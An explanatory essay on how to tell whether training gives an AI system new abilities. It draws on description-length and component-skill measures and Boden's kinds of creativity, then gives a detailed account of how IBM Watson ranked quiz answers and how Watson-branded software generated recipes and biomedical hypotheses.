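Locating a computation in a network with billions of weights is a research project in itself, and showing that it was absent before training is harder. Donoway and colleagues note that researchers who see only a model's behaviour can be unable to tell a latent ability from a missing one. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One training example may be enough to show which reply the user wants, without teaching the model any arithmetic.

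They propose measuring, in bits, how much a model absorbs from its training data. Before the model learns from each example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. An answer that the model expected takes few bits, and a surprising one takes many. They add up these costs, then subtract what the same number of unseen examples would cost with the finished model:

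excess description length = total cost during training − n × average cost per new example afterwards

If four examples need 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new example, the result is 12 − 4 = 8 bits. Random answers give an average of zero because they contain no pattern that could help with new examples. Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to produce different patterns. When a task has many separate parts, they expect the amount absorbed per example to rise as the model comes close to having seen every part.

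The measure depends on the training procedure as well as the model. It tracks only prediction, and Donoway and colleagues state that it does not describe a model's internal representations. It could support a claim that a model learned a lot, but researchers would still have to find the new computation by other means.

### Whole solutions and component skills

Qu suggests two measurements that don't require looking inside the network. The first, "full-solution support", is pass@k on the whole problem, with k as large as is practical. The second, "primitive coverage", is the success rate of the weakest component skill in a solution, since one unreliable skill can spoil the whole solution. A researcher tests each skill separately, telling the model which operation to perform and what to perform it on.

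| | Whole solutions turn up | Whole solutions do not turn up |
|---|---|---|
| **Each skill works separately** | training can make existing successes more frequent | the model has the parts but does not put them together |
| **At least one skill fails separately** | the breakdown or the skill tests are probably wrong, or the model takes a shortcut | at least one part is probably missing |

Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Three small language models that had learned both operations performed each almost perfectly on its own, but they solved none of the 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

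Other versions of the models had trained on moving the digit by itself, but on the addition only within mixed problems. After 300 mixed examples, they sometimes solved whole problems that required the addition but almost always failed when tested on the addition alone. A researcher who relied on the separate test would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do the addition.

High coverage can mislead too. Five skills that each work 90 percent of the time give a coverage of 0.9, but all five will succeed together only 59 percent of the time if their errors are independent. Qu proposes testing whether the model has trouble combining steps by giving it the opening steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. Qu also concedes that the experiments do not yet show that coverage predicts the results of training better than full-solution support does alone.

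### The designers' menu

The menu test is the easiest to apply, because designers usually know which actions they allowed. A chess program that picks from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, so by this test it never does anything new. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) reasons similarly about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The paper classes AlphaGo's move 37, which startled expert players, as a discovery within the rules of the game, a description that also fits every legal move by a human champion.

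The result depends on whether the menu is defined as single actions or as sequences of them. A designer who lists 30 allowed actions has not listed the roughly 590 trillion sequences of ten that they can form. Similarly, a language model can spell out any poem or computer program from a fixed stock of text pieces, so if the menu is defined as that stock, no text it produces can count as new.

An action off the menu may also be worthless, such as garbled output from a damaged file. A designer who lets a program run any command has put everything the computer can do on the menu in one line.

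### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden describes three ways in which people and programs produce new ideas. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when the physician William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration means looking for new possibilities within an established style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Transformation changes one of the rules of that space, which makes new ideas possible. For example, chemists thought of organic molecules as open strings of carbon atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop that rule to explain benzene as a ring.

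*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates this distinction for language models. Combination changes where the material comes from, exploration changes the proposed solution, and transformation changes the rules that decide which solutions are allowed. Only transformation resembles gaining a behaviour the system wasn't built with.

*On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that these models could achieve combinational or exploratory creativity at most, because they learn from a given body of data. The argument is based on how the models were trained, without a before-and-after measurement, and it is weaker when training adds search, tools or feedback from outside the data.

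Boden admits that no sharp line separates exploration from transformation, since even a trivial rule change makes something possible that wasn't before. She also reports the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins's objection that transformation is only exploration at a higher level, a search among possible sets of rules. She replies that exploration leaves the original rules unchanged. But a program can change some of its rules by following others that stay fixed, so whether it has transformed anything depends on which rules someone treats as the original ones.

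*Creativity of Deep Learning* (2020), following Wiggins, separates the whole conceptual space from the smaller set of ideas that a person or program can reach by a particular method. The smaller set is close to what Li and Liu call accessible support.

### Whether a new combination counts

One view is that combining old skills creates nothing new. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, considers an English sentence about deckchairs on top of a mountain that probably nobody has said before. She does not count it as creative, because any competent speaker could have produced it using ordinary grammar. For her, a radically original idea is one that the existing rules could not have generated. By the same reasoning, a model that can already move a digit and add 3 gains no new behaviour by learning to do one after the other. Counting combinations as new behaviours would also exaggerate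 how much a system has learned, because 100 skills form 4,950 possible pairs.

The opposite view is that new combinations can count as new behaviour, because having the parts often isn't enough. Qu's models could do both operations but still failed every mixed problem. Boden's "could" refers to what a set of rules permits, and the rules of chess permit a beginner to play a brilliant game even if the beginner isn't able to. Nearly every computer program combines a few kinds of machine instruction, so if combinations never counted as new, hardly any program would either.

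In Grosse's network for "exactly one", for example, each of the three units only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but together they compute a function that none of them could compute alone.

The second answer is more useful for judging what training has done, provided it comes with conditions. A combination should count as new if the system had the separate skills before training but did not combine them within a stated budget, and if the trained system can also solve combinations it has not practised. The deckchair sentence fails these conditions because any English speaker could have made it up on request. A model that learned to solve Qu's mixed problems, including sequences that were not in its training, would meet them.

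## How Watson learned to rank answers

People built nearly all of Watson's component skills, and training determined how to combine them. For each question, IBM's DeepQA software follows a fixed sequence in which it analyses the clue, searches for possible answers, gathers and scores evidence for each one, and turns the scores into a confidence. Ferrucci and colleagues describe the whole sequence. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, by Gondek, Lally and colleagues, covers the last step, where training had the most influence.

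### From clue to candidates

Watson first looked for a word in the clue that named the type of answer. One clue about chess, for example, asks for a "maneuver" (castling). In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's team found 2,500 different type words, and about 12 percent of the clues had no type word. The 200 most common type words covered fewer than half of the clues, so hand-written programs for only those types would have missed most clues.

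Some clues contain a smaller question. One was to name the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. DeepQA can first identify the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then put their names into the rest of the clue.

Watson then searched its stored text, which included encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works. It had no internet connection during play. IBM's team chose the starting collection, and a program expanded it beforehand by fetching related web pages, cutting them into short passages and keeping the most informative ones. Watson usually collected several hundred candidate answers per clue from document titles, names in passages and database entries. A database lookup alone worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

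The right answer was among Watson's top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions. Later steps were unlikely to find it for the rest.

A few quick scorers then cut the list to about 100 candidates, using a cut-off that Watson had learned from training questions. Watson searched again for each remaining candidate, adding it to the search terms, and found passages that mentioned the candidate together with words from the clue.

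### Scoring the evidence

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate how scorers work with a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. One passage Watson found reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words and another that looks for matching word sequences each give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third scorer compares the grammatical and logical structure of the clue and the passage, and gives Nixon a higher score because he received the pardon.

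Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. Thoreau was born in 1817, so his date score counted against him.

Published figures for the scale of this scoring differ somewhat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* gives round numbers of 100 candidates, 100 pieces of evidence for each and up to 100 scorers, or about a million scores per question. Ferrucci and colleagues mention more than 50 scorers and potentially hundreds of thousands of scores. Slides from IBM Research (2010) also give hundreds of thousands of scores, but from more than 100 analysis programs.

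A candidate answer may appear in many passages, each with its own score, but the ranking step takes only one value per feature. Engineers chose how to combine the scores. For many of the passage scorers they used a "decaying sum", which adds the best score, half of the second best, a quarter of the third, and so on. Under this rule, a candidate with passages scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.975, and a candidate with four passages scoring 0.4 each gets 0.75. An ordinary sum would put the second candidate ahead, by 1.6 to 1.1. The engineers' choice of rule can therefore change which candidate scores higher before Watson applies any trained weights.

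### Turning scores into a confidence

Watson combined the features by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that converts a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The x's are a candidate's feature values, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant called the intercept. Training sets the weights and the intercept. Watson sorted the candidates by confidence, highest first.

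Suppose there are three features and two candidates, A with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and B with 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Let the intercept be −2. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, A's sum is −2 + 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.62. B's sum is 0.2, which gives 0.55. Different weights reverse the order:

| Weights | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | A |
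| 1, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | B |

A common way to find better weights is to compare each candidate's confidence with the correct value, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure multiplies the difference by each of the candidate's feature values, adds up the results for all candidates, and moves the weights in the direction of the totals. If B is the right answer, the first set of weights gives corrections of about −0.34, +0.24 and −0.13. The second feature's weight increases because B scored well on that feature and A did not.

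Watson ranks B first whenever 0.6w₂ is greater than 0.4w₁ + 0.1w₃. The intercept is the same for both candidates, so it affects Watson's confidence in each answer but not the ranking. Training can set the weights so that either candidate ranks first, but it cannot add a third candidate or a fourth feature, or separate two candidates whose feature values are identical. With only the two word-matching scorers, for example, no choice of weights would have reliably ranked Nixon above Ford.

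According to Gondek and colleagues, IBM trained Watson on about 25,000 *Jeopardy!* questions. These produced 5.7 million pairs, each matching a question with a candidate answer and having 550 features. A single model that used all 550 features would have 551 adjustable numbers, one weight per feature plus the intercept.

In the main stages of ranking, Watson's training data contained about 94 wrong candidate answers for every right one. A model that rejected every candidate would have been correct 99 percent of the time but would never have chosen an answer. After trying several remedies, the team settled on counting each wrong answer half as much as each right one during training.

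### Ranking in seven phases

Watson ranked its candidates several times, with a newly trained model at each stage.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hitlist normalisation | ranks the candidates and keeps the best 100 |
| Base | ranks them again with a model for the type of question |
| Transfer learning | adjusts the ranking for rare types of question |
| Answer merging | combines different names for the same answer |
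| Elite | ranks the best five again |
| Evidence diffusion | gives a candidate some of the evidence found for a related one |
| Multi-answers | joins candidates when the clue asks for more than one thing |

Removing bad candidates early makes the remaining scores more informative, because Watson also compares each score with those of the other candidates for the same clue. It subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. For example, if a clue asks for a country, a scorer might give 1 to candidates that are countries and 0 to the rest. If only one of ten candidates is a country, its adjusted score is 3. If nine of the ten are countries, each gets only 0.33, because being a country no longer distinguishes a candidate from most of the others.

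The transfer phase deals with a shortage of examples. The last clue of each game, called Final Jeopardy, differs from ordinary clues in its topics and complexity, but there are far fewer of them to train on. A specialized model for these clues therefore takes the general model's confidence as one of its inputs and learns how much weight to give it. The engineers also limited the features in models for rare question types, aiming for about one feature per ten training questions. A type with 300 examples would use about 30 of the 550 features.

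Answer merging produced an exchange that viewers might have taken for quick thinking. In one practice game, Watson answered "sword" to a clue about what the Lady of the Lake had given King Arthur. The host asked for something more specific, and Watson replied "Excalibur". IBM's engineers had planned for such a request, so when Watson merged the two answers, it recorded that "Excalibur" was a more specific form of "sword".

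They also decided which types of question should have their own models, including puzzles, multiple-choice questions, dates and numbers. A single weighted sum gives each feature the same weight in every clue. It can't count popularity in an answer's favour in ordinary clues and against it in puzzles unless someone supplies a separate model or an extra feature for puzzles. The simple perceptron couldn't represent "exactly one" for the same reason.

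Gondek and colleagues also tried neural networks with hidden units, decision trees and several other methods that can find conditional rules by themselves, but logistic regression consistently did better. It also had very few settings to tune, which helped because researchers often changed the scorers and had to retrain the models each time.

Two phases together resemble the network that learned "exactly one" with a single hidden unit and direct links from the inputs, because each phase can use the confidence from the one before. However, IBM's team finished training each phase on right and wrong answers before starting the next, whereas Rumelhart and colleagues trained the hidden unit only to improve the final output. If two logistic regressions were trained on "exactly one" in IBM's way, the first would fit best by giving 0.5 for all four rows, and the second could learn nothing from a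 number that never changed. Training could make Watson's intermediate confidences more accurate, but it could not turn them into a new kind of measurement.

### Where the accuracy came from

Before Watson, a team of four at IBM Research had spent six years on a question-answering system called PIQUANT. The Watson team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, then many months implementing published algorithms in similar systems, without much success. By the end of 2007 they had replaced nearly everything, including the architecture.

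| Date | System | Result on *Jeopardy!* clues |
|---|---|---|
| start of the project | PIQUANT | 13% of all clues right |
| mid-2008 | DeepQA | more than 50% of all clues right |
| end of 2008 | DeepQA | about 70% right, on the 70% of clues with the highest confidence |
| 2010 | DeepQA | about 85% right, on the 70% of clues with the highest confidence |

The team used machine learning from early on, when Watson had only two features to combine. Gondek and colleagues report more than 7,000 experiments with the ranking software. A new scorer has no effect on the ranking until training gives it a weight, so any gain in the table is hard to credit to new algorithms alone or to retraining alone.

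Gondek and colleagues compared versions of the ranking step by starting with a single logistic regression and adding their refinements in turn. Comparing scores within each clue made a small difference that was not statistically significant. Better handling of missing scores, including a feature that records whether a score is missing, added 2.4 points of accuracy. The remaining phases and the separate models for question types added another 1.6. The total gain was 4.5 points, which is small compared with the rise from 13 percent to more than 50.

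That figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, because the starting point was already a trained model and people had designed every refinement. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing the finished set of scorers with equal weights and with trained weights, a comparison neither paper reports.

The list of candidates also limited how much Watson could gain from better weights. In 2010, after adaptation, Watson got 67 percent of TREC questions right, which Ferrucci and colleagues call nearly level with its accuracy on new *Jeopardy!* clues. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates only about 85 percent of the time, so perfect ranking of those candidates could have added at most about 18 points. Any further gain had to come from better searching or more text.

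The TREC experiments also show improvement carrying over from one kind of question to another. In 2008, DeepQA got about 35 percent of TREC questions right before it was adapted to them. In 2010, after two more years of work on *Jeopardy!*, it got 51 percent right, still unadapted. Some of that work was evidently useful beyond the quiz, although we can't tell from these results how much of it was training. Adapting the system to TREC raised accuracy to more than 60 percent in 2008 and to 67 percent in 2010. This involved retraining too, but in 2008 the team also added components that other researchers had already tuned for TREC, so new weights alone don't explain that year's rise.

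### Moving Watson to medicine

AdaptWatson is Ferrucci and Brown's method for moving Watson into new fields, and medicine was one of the first IBM had in mind. Their report gives no accuracy figures for medicine, so it is evidence of how much work people expected to do, but not of how well the adapted system performed.

Much of that work comes before or between rounds of training. Researchers have to find suitable text and decide how to use its organisation, such as the separate sections on description, diagnosis and treatment that an article about a disease may have. Experts in the field then have to check Watson's answers, because it may give a correct answer that the writer of the answer key did not think of. Without this check, training and testing would count such answers as mistakes. Even these unexpected answers have to come from text Watson already has.

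Ferrucci and Brown warn against fixing the remaining errors by "mole whacking", their name for writing a fix so narrow that it handles only a few questions. They say adapting Watson to a new field requires new technology for problems that have no straightforward solution.

In their 2011 report, they predicted that Watson would need less work on inventing algorithms as the stock of them grew. They thought its spread to new fields depended on this, because inventing algorithms was the most expensive step. If they were right, later versions would have relied more on retraining and less on research.

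### Learning during a game

Watson's main training ended before a game began, but by 2010 it could also learn while playing. A *Jeopardy!* category has five clues, and the correct answer is usually revealed after each one. If the first two answers in a category with an obscure title are both months, a player can reasonably expect another month. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2013) that Watson learned from these revealed answers, and that its accuracy rose by about 4 percent from the first clue in a category to the last.

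Easier clues do not seem to explain Watson's improvement. In the second round of past games, human contestants correctly answered about 72 percent of Daily Doubles, the clues they bet on, in the top two rows of the board, but only about 57 percent in the bottom row. If the clues usually came up from top to bottom, they were getting harder as Watson improved.

IBM's team built Watson to learn from a category during a game. The team had not seen the answers beforehand, so what Watson learned about a particular category was not part of the design.

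The order in which players choose clues affects how much of this learning is possible. Using records of past episodes, Tesauro and colleagues modelled an ordinary contestant as staying in the same category 60 percent of the time and usually picking the top remaining square in it. Champions instead hunted for Daily Doubles, which rarely appear in the top row, and did so openly when they played against Watson.

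This probably also made it harder for Watson to learn, because an opponent who opens a category on the fourth row makes Watson face a difficult clue before any answers in that category have been revealed. But hunting for Daily Doubles is enough to explain the champions' choices, and Tesauro and colleagues do not suggest that the champions were trying to disrupt Watson's learning.

### Toronto and Pyongyang

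Watson could not learn from earlier clues in the category before it answered "Toronto", because Final Jeopardy has only one clue. Ferrucci (2011) explained what had gone wrong two weeks after the broadcast in *Smartest Machine*, a set of answers to viewers' questions.

Watson gave little weight to category names, including "U.S. Cities". Ferrucci cited earlier games as part of the reason. Answers in categories called "U.S. Cities" had included shuffleboard, the Erie Canal and the Emerald City, which all had some connection with an American city but were not American cities themselves. The clue about the airports also referred to the city only as "its", with no word for the type of answer required. Watson found more evidence connecting Toronto with the Second World War, through the city's Lester Pearson airport, which put Toronto narrowly ahead.

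When IBM's team changed the clue to begin "This U.S. city", Watson ranked Chicago first, with higher confidence. Its weights and stored text had not changed, so it already had what it needed to find the answer. With the original wording, it had not connected the category name with the missing type word, which most people would do without noticing.

The low weight on category names was probably good overall. Training sets weights that work well across thousands of clues, so a weight that is right on average will be wrong for some of them. Raising it might have prevented the Toronto answer but led to wrong answers on clues about shuffleboard. The better solution is to recognise when a category name describes the answer, but that requires another measurement, which logistic regression can't create.

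Gondek and colleagues describe a similar error that the team did fix. For one clue, Watson had to name the country that travellers can reach by flying into Sunan International Airport. The answer is North Korea, but most texts say the airport is in Pyongyang, so the evidence for the city was much stronger than the evidence for the country. That evidence could outweigh the fact that Pyongyang is not a country.

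To address this, the engineers added an evidence diffusion phase. It copies Pyongyang's scores to North Korea if North Korea is the right type of answer, Pyongyang is not, and a suitable relation connects the two, such as one being located in the other. Training then determines how much the copied scores count. People chose which relations qualified, because Watson had no general way to determine that "located in" is relevant to this clue and that "formerly ruled by", which connects Pyongyang with Japan, is not.

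### How much of Watson learned

In *Weighing Watson's Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Lillian Lee said that machine learning was part of several crucial stages of Watson's processing. She was answering a criticism some observers had made of Deep Blue, IBM's earlier chess computer, that it had succeeded through brute force. The papers support her. Besides the weights, Watson learned the cut-off for its first filter and parts of its strategy for betting and buzzing. Some of the scorers also contained trained models.

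Watson also learned some general facts statistically from large amounts of text. Ferrucci's examples were that people earn degrees at schools and that inventors patent inventions. But he added that its more complex knowledge still came from collections of concepts and rules that people had written by hand, and that the real challenge was to learn these automatically.

In the same article as Lee, Ferrucci attributed the breakthrough to how his team had combined the parts, which was the work of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a compatible view. It says that Watson learned which existing modules to rely on for a given question, whether or not those modules had learned anything themselves. That does not make Watson a meta-learning program, which learns how to learn as well as looking for a function that fits its data, though the encyclopedia says one might be tempted to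 call it one.

Watson also could not yet study its own mistakes and invent ways to prevent them, as its researchers did after every test run. Ferrucci told Communications of the ACM that a system able to work beyond one field would have to learn from its own failures, partly by interacting with its users.

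## New recipes and research hypotheses from systems sold as Watson

The quiz machine chose its answers from text that people had already written. IBM later used the Watson name for software that was supposed to compose recipes no cook had written down and propose untested hypotheses about diseased cells. These projects are the best public evidence that something called Watson produced something new, although none of them simply reused the quiz machine.

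### How Chef Watson composed a recipe

IBM promoted its recipe software as Chef Watson. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (Varshney, Pinel and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with three main parts, which generate ideas for dishes, score them, and work out how to cook them. All three draw on a database of existing recipes (25,000 from the website Wikia), descriptions of regional cuisines, and records of the chemical compounds in each ingredient.

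A user picks a key ingredient, one or more cuisines and a type of dish, such as soup or quiche. The software then generates thousands or millions of ingredient lists. Varshney and colleagues suggest doing this with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to existing recipes and recombines parts of them. More than 10²⁴ recipes are possible for some dishes and cuisines. A computer listing a billion a second would need about 30 million years to get through them all, so nobody at IBM could have thought of each one beforehand.

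The software ranks its ingredient lists by how surprising a person should find them, how pleasant they should smell and how well the ingredients go together. The user chooses one, usually from the top ten, and the software adds quantities and cooking steps.

Varshney and colleagues considered the ranking their main advance. They contrasted their system with AARON, a program that produced 150 pictures a night. Its creator, Harold Cohen, had to look through them all and choose five to print.

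Like the quiz machine, Chef Watson generates many candidates and ranks them. IBM could train the quiz machine's ranking on whole answers marked right or wrong, but new recipes have no such marks because nobody has tasted them. Chef Watson therefore has to predict the quality of a dish from its parts.

### Scoring surprise and pleasantness

Chef Watson's measure of novelty is Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new recipe changes an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability p(M) for each known recipe M, in effect a weight for how good a guide that recipe is to what dishes are like. After seeing a new recipe A, the observer revises the weights to p(M|A) by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The surprise is the gap between the old weights and the new ones, added up over all known recipes:

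surprise = Σ p(M|A) × log₂ [p(M|A) / p(M)]

Suppose an observer knows two recipes and gives each a weight of 0.5. A new recipe fits the first one nine times as well as the second, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, for a surprise of 0.53 bits. If the observer had started with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same recipe would have moved them only to about 0.99 and 0.01, for a surprise of 0.10 bits. As Varshney and colleagues stress, one person may find a dish novel when another does not.

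Taken literally, the formula gives zero surprise to a recipe that fits every known recipe equally badly, however strange it is, because the recipe leaves all the weights unchanged. Varshney and colleagues warn that the estimates must cope with things missing from the data, because the aim is to make something completely new. *Crossing Boundaries* (2025), which studies novelty in recipes from different cultures, scores combinations that have never appeared before separately from shifts in the pattern of combinations.

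All these scores compare a recipe with other recipes, so even a high score is no evidence that the software gained an ability.

To model how pleasant a compound smells, Varshney and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of chemical properties to 70 human ratings. They started with tens of properties, such as the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, and kept the few that best predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The model can estimate the pleasantness of a compound that nobody has rated.

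To rate a dish from its compounds, they assume that the pleasantness of a mixture is roughly a weighted average of the pleasantness of its parts, which some experiments support. If three quarters of a smell comes from a compound rated 0.8 and one quarter from a compound rated 0.4, the predicted rating is 0.7.

This part of Chef Watson is most like the quiz machine's ranking, since in both, people chose what to measure and labelled the examples used to fit the weights. Varshney and colleagues write that "idea generation can only use attributes in the data model and nothing more". They deliberately left out the sound of food, although it affects flavour, so their software could not rank a dish higher for how it sounds when bitten.

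They report that people rated some of its recipes, including a Caymanian plantain dessert, as more creative than existing ones online. They don't give the ratings or the number of judges, so this is weak evidence that the recipes were good. The claim that they were new is easier to accept, because the software had so many combinations to choose from and ranked unfamiliar ones highly.

### Predicting which proteins act on p53

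The research claims are easier to check. IBM and Baylor College of Medicine used text mining to study p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. Other proteins, called kinases, regulate p53 by attaching phosphate groups to it. The Hospitalist reported that people have more than 500 kinases and that biologists knew of 33 that act on p53.

*Automated hypothesis generation based on mining scientific literature* (Spangler, Wilkins and colleagues, 2014) presented a prototype called KnIT that searches published papers for more of these kinases. The paper's summary does not mention Watson, but *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research* (Bakkar, Kovalik and colleagues, 2017) cites it as an earlier use of "IBM Watson".

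The Baylor and IBM researchers first tested KnIT by giving it only literature published up to 2003, when biologists had found about half of the 33 p53 kinases. KnIT extracted 74 kinases from that literature. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Software mines literature for clues on cancer protein*, the software identified seven of nine p53 kinases that biologists discovered afterwards. Half of 33 would leave 16 or 17 to discover, so those not counted in the nine were probably not among the 74.

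Researchers who test software on old papers already know the answers, which can influence how they build the software. Choi, Dayaram and colleagues (2018) report a harder test in *Literature-based automated discovery of tumor suppressor p53 phosphorylation and inhibition by NEK2*, on kinases not yet known to act on p53.

Their software searched the 21 million abstracts available in January 2014 and found 240,000 that mentioned human kinases. For each kinase, it counted the relevant words in the abstracts about it. It then compared the counts for every pair of kinases, a and b, by cosine similarity:

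similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Suppose the words "mitosis", "damage" and "insulin" occur 4, 3 and 0 times for one kinase, 8, 6 and 0 times for a second, and 0, 3 and 4 times for a third. The first two have a similarity of 1, because their words occur in the same proportions. The first and third have a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36.

The software links similar kinases into a network and spreads a score outwards from the ones known to act on p53, a method called graph diffusion. A kinase can therefore score well because its neighbours resemble the known ones, even if the abstracts about it have less in common with those about the known kinases.

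Choi and colleagues took 26 kinases from the top and bottom of the resulting ranking and tested each in two ways. Nine strongly phosphorylated p53 in a test tube, and 12 bound to it in human cells. Six did both, and 11 did neither. The six that did both ranked higher than chance would easily explain (P = 0.0046).

Fierce Healthcare had earlier repeated a report that seven in ten of the software's predictions were correct. That figure is not comparable with six of 26 (23 percent), because Choi and colleagues deliberately included kinases that the software had ranked low.

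The researchers then studied one of the six, NEK2, in depth. The software had predicted only that NEK2 phosphorylates p53. In experiments, the researchers found where on p53 it does so and showed that it suppresses p53. When they added p53 to cancer cells that lacked it, about 14 percent of the cells showed signs of dying, but only 2 percent did when they added NEK2 too.

### Predicting proteins altered in ALS

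Bakkar and colleagues applied a similar method to ALS, a usually fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They studied proteins that bind to RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions. Researchers had already linked mutations in 11 of these proteins to ALS. Watson again used graph diffusion, this time to rank 1,467 others by how similar the language in abstracts about them was to the language in abstracts about the 11.

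They too began by withholding later papers from Watson. Using only abstracts published before 2013, Watson ranked 1,439 proteins, including four whose mutations researchers linked to ALS between 2013 and 2017. These four came 1st, 50th, 89th and 165th. All were in the top eighth of the list, but a laboratory that tested only the first ten would have found just one.

For the new predictions, Bakkar and colleagues used abstracts up to the end of 2015 and focused on the ten highest-ranked proteins. Earlier research had shown that two of these were altered in ALS, so they tested the other eight in spinal cord and brain tissue from people with and without the disease, and in nerve cells grown from patients' stem cells. They counted a protein as altered if at least two methods showed a significant difference between patients and controls.

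They report that eight of Watson's ten top-ranked proteins were altered in ALS. Three of the eight had earlier links to the disease. Of the seven proteins without such links, five were altered and two were not. After Watson had ranked one of the five, Caprin-1, another laboratory published independent evidence of its involvement in ALS.

Three proteins from near the bottom of the list showed no differences between patients and controls, which suggests that the ranking was informative. But Bakkar and colleagues did not test a random sample, so nobody knows how many proteins would pass by chance. If half would, at least five of the seven would pass 23 percent of the time, and all three low-ranked proteins would fail 12.5 percent of the time. Both would happen together only about 3 percent of the time, so the ranking was probably better than chance even on this pessimistic assumption. Bakkar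 and colleagues calculate a probability of about one in a billion, but they assume that only 5 percent of the proteins are altered and count the three with earlier links as successes.

The ranking placed a protein called hnRNPH2 sixth, probably because its name resembles that of a protein already linked to ALS, but hnRNPH2 failed the tests. It placed DDX58 only 769th, although other researchers reported in 2016 that DDX58 is altered in ALS. DDX58 detects viruses, which makes it very unlike the known examples, and a method that looks for resemblance to past discoveries will tend to miss such proteins.

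### New outputs without new abilities

The three projects share a broad pattern with the quiz machine, although they differ in most of the details.

| System | Source of candidates | Basis of the ranking | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz machine | stored text and databases | weights trained on answered questions | known answers |
| Chef Watson | changed and recombined recipes | surprise, predicted pleasantness and pairing | cooks and diners |
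| p53 software | kinases named in abstracts | similarity to known p53 kinases | laboratory tests |
| ALS software | a published list of RNA-binding proteins | similarity to 11 known proteins | tests on patients' tissue and cells |

Chef Watson comes closest to inventing its candidates. Boden would probably class its recipes as combination or exploration, since the software never changes the rules for what counts as a recipe. The ALS software's users supplied its list of candidates, and each hypothesis had the same form, that a particular protein on the list is altered in ALS. All 1,467 hypotheses were therefore fixed before the software read any abstracts, and reading the abstracts only changed their order.

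That ranking was still valuable, because nobody knew which of the hypotheses were true and testing them all would have cost too much. But ranking hnRNPU first did not give the software any new ability. Similarly, a computer that multiplies two random 30-digit numbers will almost certainly produce a number nobody has ever seen, but it will be no better at arithmetic afterwards.

The Watson family gained the ability to rank proteins for ALS, which the quiz machine could not do. People added this ability by writing the software for comparing abstracts, choosing the disease and supplying the known examples. A company can add abilities to a brand by selling another program under the same name.

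### Whether cooks and scientists should care

A cook or a biologist could reply that new outputs are what they want. Diners judge a dish without asking whether the cook learned anything by making it. Cancer researchers can use the finding about NEK2 whether or not the software that pointed to it changed in the process. Chemists also get credit for new compounds they make by repeating a familiar procedure.

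Varshney and colleagues build this view into their definition of creativity, which they take from research on people. They define a creative product as one that suitably knowledgeable people judge to be new and also appropriate, useful or valuable. The definition concerns only the product and its audience, so a system with a completely fixed procedure could meet it repeatedly.

The reply is right about why these systems are worth using. The p53 software went through more abstracts than any person could read, and laboratory tests supported some of its suggestions. Watson can therefore have helped to make a discovery even if it gained no new ability.

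The difference matters more to someone deciding what to trust the software with next. If its procedure stays the same, it will keep ranking proteins like DDX58 too low, however many good suggestions it makes about more typical ones. Its users could add DDX58 to the known examples, which would presumably raise the ranking of other proteins whose abstracts mention viruses. The software would then suggest different proteins, but only from the list its users gave it.

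## How Watson learned to bet and buzz

Watson had a second learning system, which helped it decide how to play. Besides answering clues, a *Jeopardy!* player has to choose how much to bet, which clue to take next and whether to buzz. Watson learned to rank answers by training on old questions whose answers were known, but nobody had a list of correct bets. IBM's team therefore let part of the strategy software learn from the results of millions of simulated games. Tesauro and colleagues describe the methods and measure how much they helped.

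Jeopardy! has three hidden clues called Daily Doubles, one in the first round and two in the second. Only the player who picks a Daily Double may answer it, and they must first bet at least $5 and at most the greater of their score and a limit for the round. In Final Jeopardy, players see only the category before they write down their bets.

| Decision | Watson's options | Main method |
|---|---|---|
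| Daily Double bet | any allowed amount | a neural network trained by reinforcement learning |
| Final Jeopardy bet | any amount up to its score | the best reply to a statistical model of human bets |
| Next clue | any unused square | the probability that each square hides a Daily Double |
| Buzzing | buzz or stay silent | a confidence threshold, recalculated near the end of the game |

### A simulator without questions

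Reinforcement learning needed far more games than Watson could have played against people, so the team wrote a program that simulated the quiz. They based it on records of about 3,000 episodes from J! Archive, a fan-run website.

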